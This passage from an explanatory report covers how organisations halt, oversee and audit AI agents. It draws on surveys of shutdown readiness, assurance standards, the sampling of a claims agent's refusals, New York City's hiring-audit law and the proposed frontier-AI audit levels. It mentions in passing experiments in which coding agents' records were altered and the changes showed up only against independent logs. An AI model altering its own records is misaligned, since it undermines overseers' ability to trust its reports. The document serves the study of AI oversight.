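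Halting a faulty agent limits how many customers the fault affects, but it doesn't help explain a refusal already sent. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Another 39% didn't know whether they had a documented process, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). The products may be part of the difficulty. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, although these four can act on their own. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

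The poll question closest to defensibility was whether respondents trusted their organisation to investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. According to the global press release, 43% had "high confidence", but in a blog post ISACA (2026) describes the same 43% as "completely or fairly confident", which is weaker. In Europe, 42% were confident, but only 11% were completely confident.

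### What surveys can show

These answers are evidence of what professionals believe about their employers. A privacy specialist may not know how to halt an AI system when an engineer at the same organisation does, and a confident manager may never have tried to assemble the file for one decision. The results are also percentages of people rather than organisations, and several respondents may work for the same employer. The European press release blurs this distinction when it opens with the claim that "most organisations" can't say how quickly they could halt an AI system. The questions concerned AI systems in general, so the answers may not hold for agents.

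ISACA has a commercial interest in the gap it reports, since the press release with the 56% figure also advertises its AI courses and three new professional credentials. That is a reason to check the exact question behind each headline figure, as the "high confidence" figure shows, but it doesn't make the figures wrong. ISACA's respondents are the people an organisation would ask for the evidence.

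Academic interviews also show that people use the same word for different practices. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), early adopters who build multi-agent systems explained what they meant by transparency. Some meant an explanation of how the system reached an answer. One wanted "an audit log of what happened" between the agents, in order, and others wanted measurements for checking the output. All of them could answer yes to a survey asking whether their agents were transparent, yet keep quite different records.

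An organisation can learn more about its position by checking files than by asking staff how confident they are. The insurer could choose 30 refusals at random and ask for the register entry, the approval, the agent's version and the dates behind each one. If all 30 files were complete, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of its refusals lacked a complete file. If staff could not find the approval for any of the first three, the insurer would know it had a problem without checking the other 27.

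## How audits work and what studies of them have found

An insurer that checks 30 of its own files learns whether its records are in order, but everyone else must take its word for the result. An outside audit can give customers, business partners and regulators better grounds for confidence. How much better depends on what the auditor examined and how much of the evidence they could see.

### The steps of an assurance engagement

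Accountants call this kind of work an assurance engagement. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard for engagements about something other than past financial figures. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* adapted its definition of an auditable claim from the standard's conditions for accepting an engagement.

Suppose a shop that sells the insurer's laptop cover worries about unfair refusals. The insurer tells the shop, "Every claim that our agent refused from February to July 2026 was within the limits in our decision register." The shop asks for an audit of that statement.

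| Step | What the standard requires | The insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the parties | A responsible party, an auditor, and intended users other than the responsible party | The insurer, an audit firm and the shop |
| Define the subject matter | Something that a person can measure or evaluate against criteria | About 2,500 refusals |
| Check the criteria | Relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable criteria that the users can see | The limits in the register, which the shop must be able to read |
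| Check the evidence | A reasonable expectation that the auditor can obtain it | Claim files, the agent's logs and the list of letters posted |
| Report | A written conclusion that gives reasonable or limited assurance | A report to the shop |

The auditor considers most of these steps before agreeing to do the work. If the insurer's software supplier won't release the logs and the auditor can't reach a conclusion without them, the auditor has to decline the work unless a law requires it. Once the work has started, the auditor can't agree to change its terms without a reasonable justification, and even then can't disregard evidence collected before the change. So an insurer can't drop March from the audit period just because the March files look bad.

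For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the insurer's statement is correct in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. The standard sets no percentage for either level. But for reasonable assurance, the auditor must do more to learn how the insurer's controls work than ask the staff who run them.

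Auditors also have to consider materiality. Under the rule in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one refusal above the limit would contradict the insurer's statement. An auditor who found one such refusal among 2,500 might still give a favourable opinion under ISAE 3000 because a single mistake may not matter to the shop, though it would matter a great deal to the customer whose claim was refused.

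Some reports that resemble audits offer no assurance in this sense. The standard excludes consulting work and engagements where the firm only carries out procedures agreed with the client. A buyer who receives a vendor's "independent review" should check the type of engagement and the level of assurance before reading the findings.

### What 59 clean files show

Few auditors would read all 2,500 files. Suppose the auditor draws 59 at random and finds no deviation, meaning no refusal that broke the register's limits. If 5% of all refusals had broken them, each file drawn would have a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 59 were clean would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 files the chance would be 5.1%. So 59 is the smallest clean sample that lets the auditor conclude, with 95% confidence, that the deviation rate is below 5%. A sample of 59 would also be enough for 50,000 refusals,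 because the size of the whole group hardly affects the result.

| True share of refusals outside the limits | Chance that 59 random files are all clean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

A clean sample of 59 files makes a deviation rate of 10% very unlikely, but it fits easily with a rate of 1% or 2%. To support a rate below 1%, the auditor would need 299 clean files. An auditor who expects an occasional deviation can plan for 93 files, allow one deviation, and still support a rate below 5%. One deviation in 59 files supports only a rate below about 7.8%.

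The laptop claim could still be a deviation. A 5% deviation rate would mean 125 deviations among the 2,500 refusals, and the laptop file had only a 2.4% chance of being sampled. The result is weaker for unusual claims. If a fifth of refusals depend on the customer's excuse for reporting late, about 12 of the 59 files will be of this kind, and 12 clean files show only that the deviation rate for this group is likely to be below 22%. The auditor could draw more files from that group and read every refusal that a customer has challenged, as long as the report keeps those results separate from those of the random sample.

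The results also depend on the list from which the auditor draws the sample. If the agent's log omits a refusal, a sample from that log can't include it, so the auditor has to check first that the log is complete. If someone reworded the agent's instructions in May, a sample from the whole period mixes the results of two different agents. With ordinary software, an auditor might test a fixed rule once and expect the program to apply it the same way every time, but an agent may decide identical claims differently.

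Finally, the sampling formula assumes that auditors recognise every deviation in the files they examine. If they noticed only half, a 5% deviation rate would produce an apparently clean sample 22% of the time instead of 4.8%. Trained auditors probably do better than the online volunteers who missed most rule-based errors in emissions figures, but they may still miss some deviations.

### Management systems, models and decisions

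A vendor asked about refused claims may respond with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to control its AI. An auditor can find all of these satisfactory without reading any of the refusals.

| Object of the audit | Typical evidence | What it could show about the laptop claim |
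|---|---|---|
| Management system | Policies, appointments, risk assessments and minutes of reviews | Whether the insurer had a process for approving and monitoring its agent |
| Model | Test results and, with enough access, training data and internal workings | How often the model misreads dates |
| Decisions in use | Claim files, run logs, approvals and letters | How often refusals followed the rules and, if the auditor reads the laptop file, whether this one did |

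Raji and colleagues (2020) described an internal audit process in which a company examines its own algorithms before release. Mökander and colleagues (2024) divided audits of language models into three layers: the developer's governance, the model, and the applications built on it. The laptop agent belongs in the application layer, but even an application audit usually describes a product's general behaviour.

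The insurer's internal auditors could examine all three objects. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal audit as a management function that gives independent assurance about an organisation's governance, and recommends it as a complement to outside evaluation. Internal auditors can often see confidential files without negotiating a contract, and can return whenever the agent changes. But they work for the company they audit, so a customer has less reason to rely on them. ISAE 3000 requires an outside auditor to ask what the internal auditors found.

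### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The best evidence about compulsory AI audits comes from New York City. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

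The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further. Local Law 144 requires the employer to report the ratio but sets no minimum. It also doesn't require an audit for age bias, the subject of the largest group of claims against Workday.

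For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. The other 373 employers may have had no such tool, decided that theirs was outside the law, failed to find an auditor, completed an audit but withheld it, or put the report where nobody could find it. The paper calls this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but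 can't identify those that don't.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may well have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a financial reason to keep them private. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and, according to the paper, a discrimination case can cost much more. The law may therefore discourage employers from publishing the audits that applicants would most want to see.

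### A second look at the same audits

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

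Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence, and how the employers had posted the results. DCWP had not followed its own formal review procedure or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews started from the same published audits, so the gap is probably due more to the reviewers' care and expertise than to secret information.

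The 17 are potential violations, and several may concern one company. The 32 companies had already published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted no audit. It does suggest that a published audit offers little protection unless someone competent reads it.

The city mostly waited for complaints, but people had trouble filing them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. *Null Compliance* says DCWP lacks the power to start its own investigations, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement, which the city rarely used.

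DCWP replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and more technical help. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to investigate all the potential violations.

Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, an increase in the agency's staff and funding, and a new division for research and data analysis. It lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The low publication rate from the law's first months may therefore be a poor predictor of what employers do in 2027.

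### What access adds

An employer usually leases its hiring tool, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. The auditor can still calculate selection rates from the tool's results, but will find it much harder to learn why the rates differ or whether the vendor has changed the tool since the audit.

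The same limits would apply to an audit of the laptop agent. An auditor with only the insurer's public documents can check whether those documents contradict one another. An auditor who can also submit test claims can test whether the postcode affects decisions, but needs the insurer's and supplier's records to learn what happened on the day of a particular refusal.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make a similar case about the companies that develop the most capable models. They report that most outside assessments of these developers use publicly available information and products. When a developer grants more access, it does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and whether the results are published. Readers of a published assessment may not know whether negative findings were softened or withheld.

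They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an auditor must take on trust:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor assesses a particular system in a limited period and relies heavily on information from the company.
- Level 2 adds more non-public information and looks at risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements.
- Level 3 takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes.
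- Level 4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier model developers in general and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced of them. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. The levels could help a buyer see what the auditors accepted without checking, much as the difference between reasonable and limited assurance does in accounting.

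The proposal relies on argument and comparisons with other industries, and does not measure how many more faults an auditor finds at level 2 than at level 1. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from a larger market for audits. The experiments on coding agents' logs offer more direct evidence, though about a narrower task. In them, comparing a record with an independent log exposed far more alterations than reading the record alone.

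Giving auditors more access creates costs and risks for the audited company. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect the company's secrets, such as letting only some auditors read sensitive files, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The insurer could use the same arrangement for hospital letters.

### Audit laws for frontier developers

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the law with those of California and New York, which require developers to describe how they use outside assessors but don't require an audit.

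The Illinois audit duty covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The audits examine the developer's safety practices rather than individual decisions, and a customer whose laptop claim was refused could not use the law to get an answer from the insurer or its model supplier.

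The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance only with its section on the developer's safety framework and related disclosures. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is in a separate section. Law firms' summaries, however, describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act.

Under that framework, the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes its own precautions. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". A developer with a strict, detailed framework could therefore fail an audit that a developer with vaguer promises would pass. The law limits this problem by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects, including outside assessments, security and internal use of models,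 but developers still largely decide how strict their commitments are.

Other proposals would extend such duties. A New York State Senate bill would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check compliance with their own frameworks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a federal bill that goes further by having verifiers assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The government would also license and oversee the verifiers.

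A Massachusetts bill would have required annual audits from 1 January 2027. Two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed it, arguing that the audit requirements raised practical problems. Their members would have to pay for the audits, but Latham & Watkins gives the concern some support, since it expects a shortage of qualified firms even for the later Illinois deadline. Financial auditors may know little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

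### Audits that lend credit without scrutiny

A weak audit can leave people worse informed than no audit, because it gives them a reason to stop asking questions. A job applicant who sees an employer's posted bias audit may assume that someone judged the tool fair, although New York City's Local Law 144 requires no such judgment. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits of AI developers could turn into a "checkbox exercise". The usual remedies are rules on auditors' independence, criteria fixed in advance, rights of access and published findings. New York City and Illinois have adopted different versions of these remedies.

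| | Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The auditor has no financial stake in the company or the outcome | Neither party has a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result |
| Criteria | The city fixes what the auditor calculates but sets no pass mark | The developer must follow its own framework on subjects the law lists |
| Access | The auditor usually has no direct access to the vendor's systems | The auditor sees all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
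| Publication | The employer posts a summary on its own website | The developer posts a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

In both places, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is guaranteed. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that companies hire auditors on standard terms, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They also call for research into ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The potential breaches the Comptroller found in New York suggest that an independence rule also needs enforcement.

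Criteria fixed in advance help much less if the company wrote them, as when an insurer asks an auditor to check its refusals against its own unfair 30-day rule. ISAE 3000 gives the auditor some protection because it requires criteria to be relevant, complete and neutral, and an auditor who finds them unsuitable can't accept the engagement as it stands. But the auditor still relies on professional judgment, and might not notice that a rule broke discrimination law.

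Illinois gives auditors a stronger right of access, but it lets developers bar them from copying documents or taking notes where secrecy requires it. These limits could make it harder for another expert to check the auditor's work. The auditor's report must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, so readers can at least see how much of the conclusion depends on the company's own statements.

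Publication works only if outsiders know which companies are supposed to publish a report. New York City has no central register of audits, and an employer that posts nothing need not explain why. If every large employer had to declare whether it used a covered tool, a missing audit would become evidence of a violation. Illinois avoids most of this problem because few companies meet its thresholds and those that do must register with the state. Illinois allows redactions for trade secrets and security, but the developer must describe and justify them. The developer also redacts the copy it sends to the state.

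Brundage and colleagues point out that a published audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its model or the software around it. They recommend that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions end. In the shop's case, a favourable report on the insurer's refusals would lapse on the day the insurer installed a new version of its agent.

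Even a modest audit requirement may change how companies behave before the auditor arrives. An insurer that expects an auditor to sample 59 files, for example, will probably make sure that its agent saves the dates and approvals. Local Law 144 also created a market for auditors and some public information where there had been almost none. But *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, because they don't know which employers use the tools.
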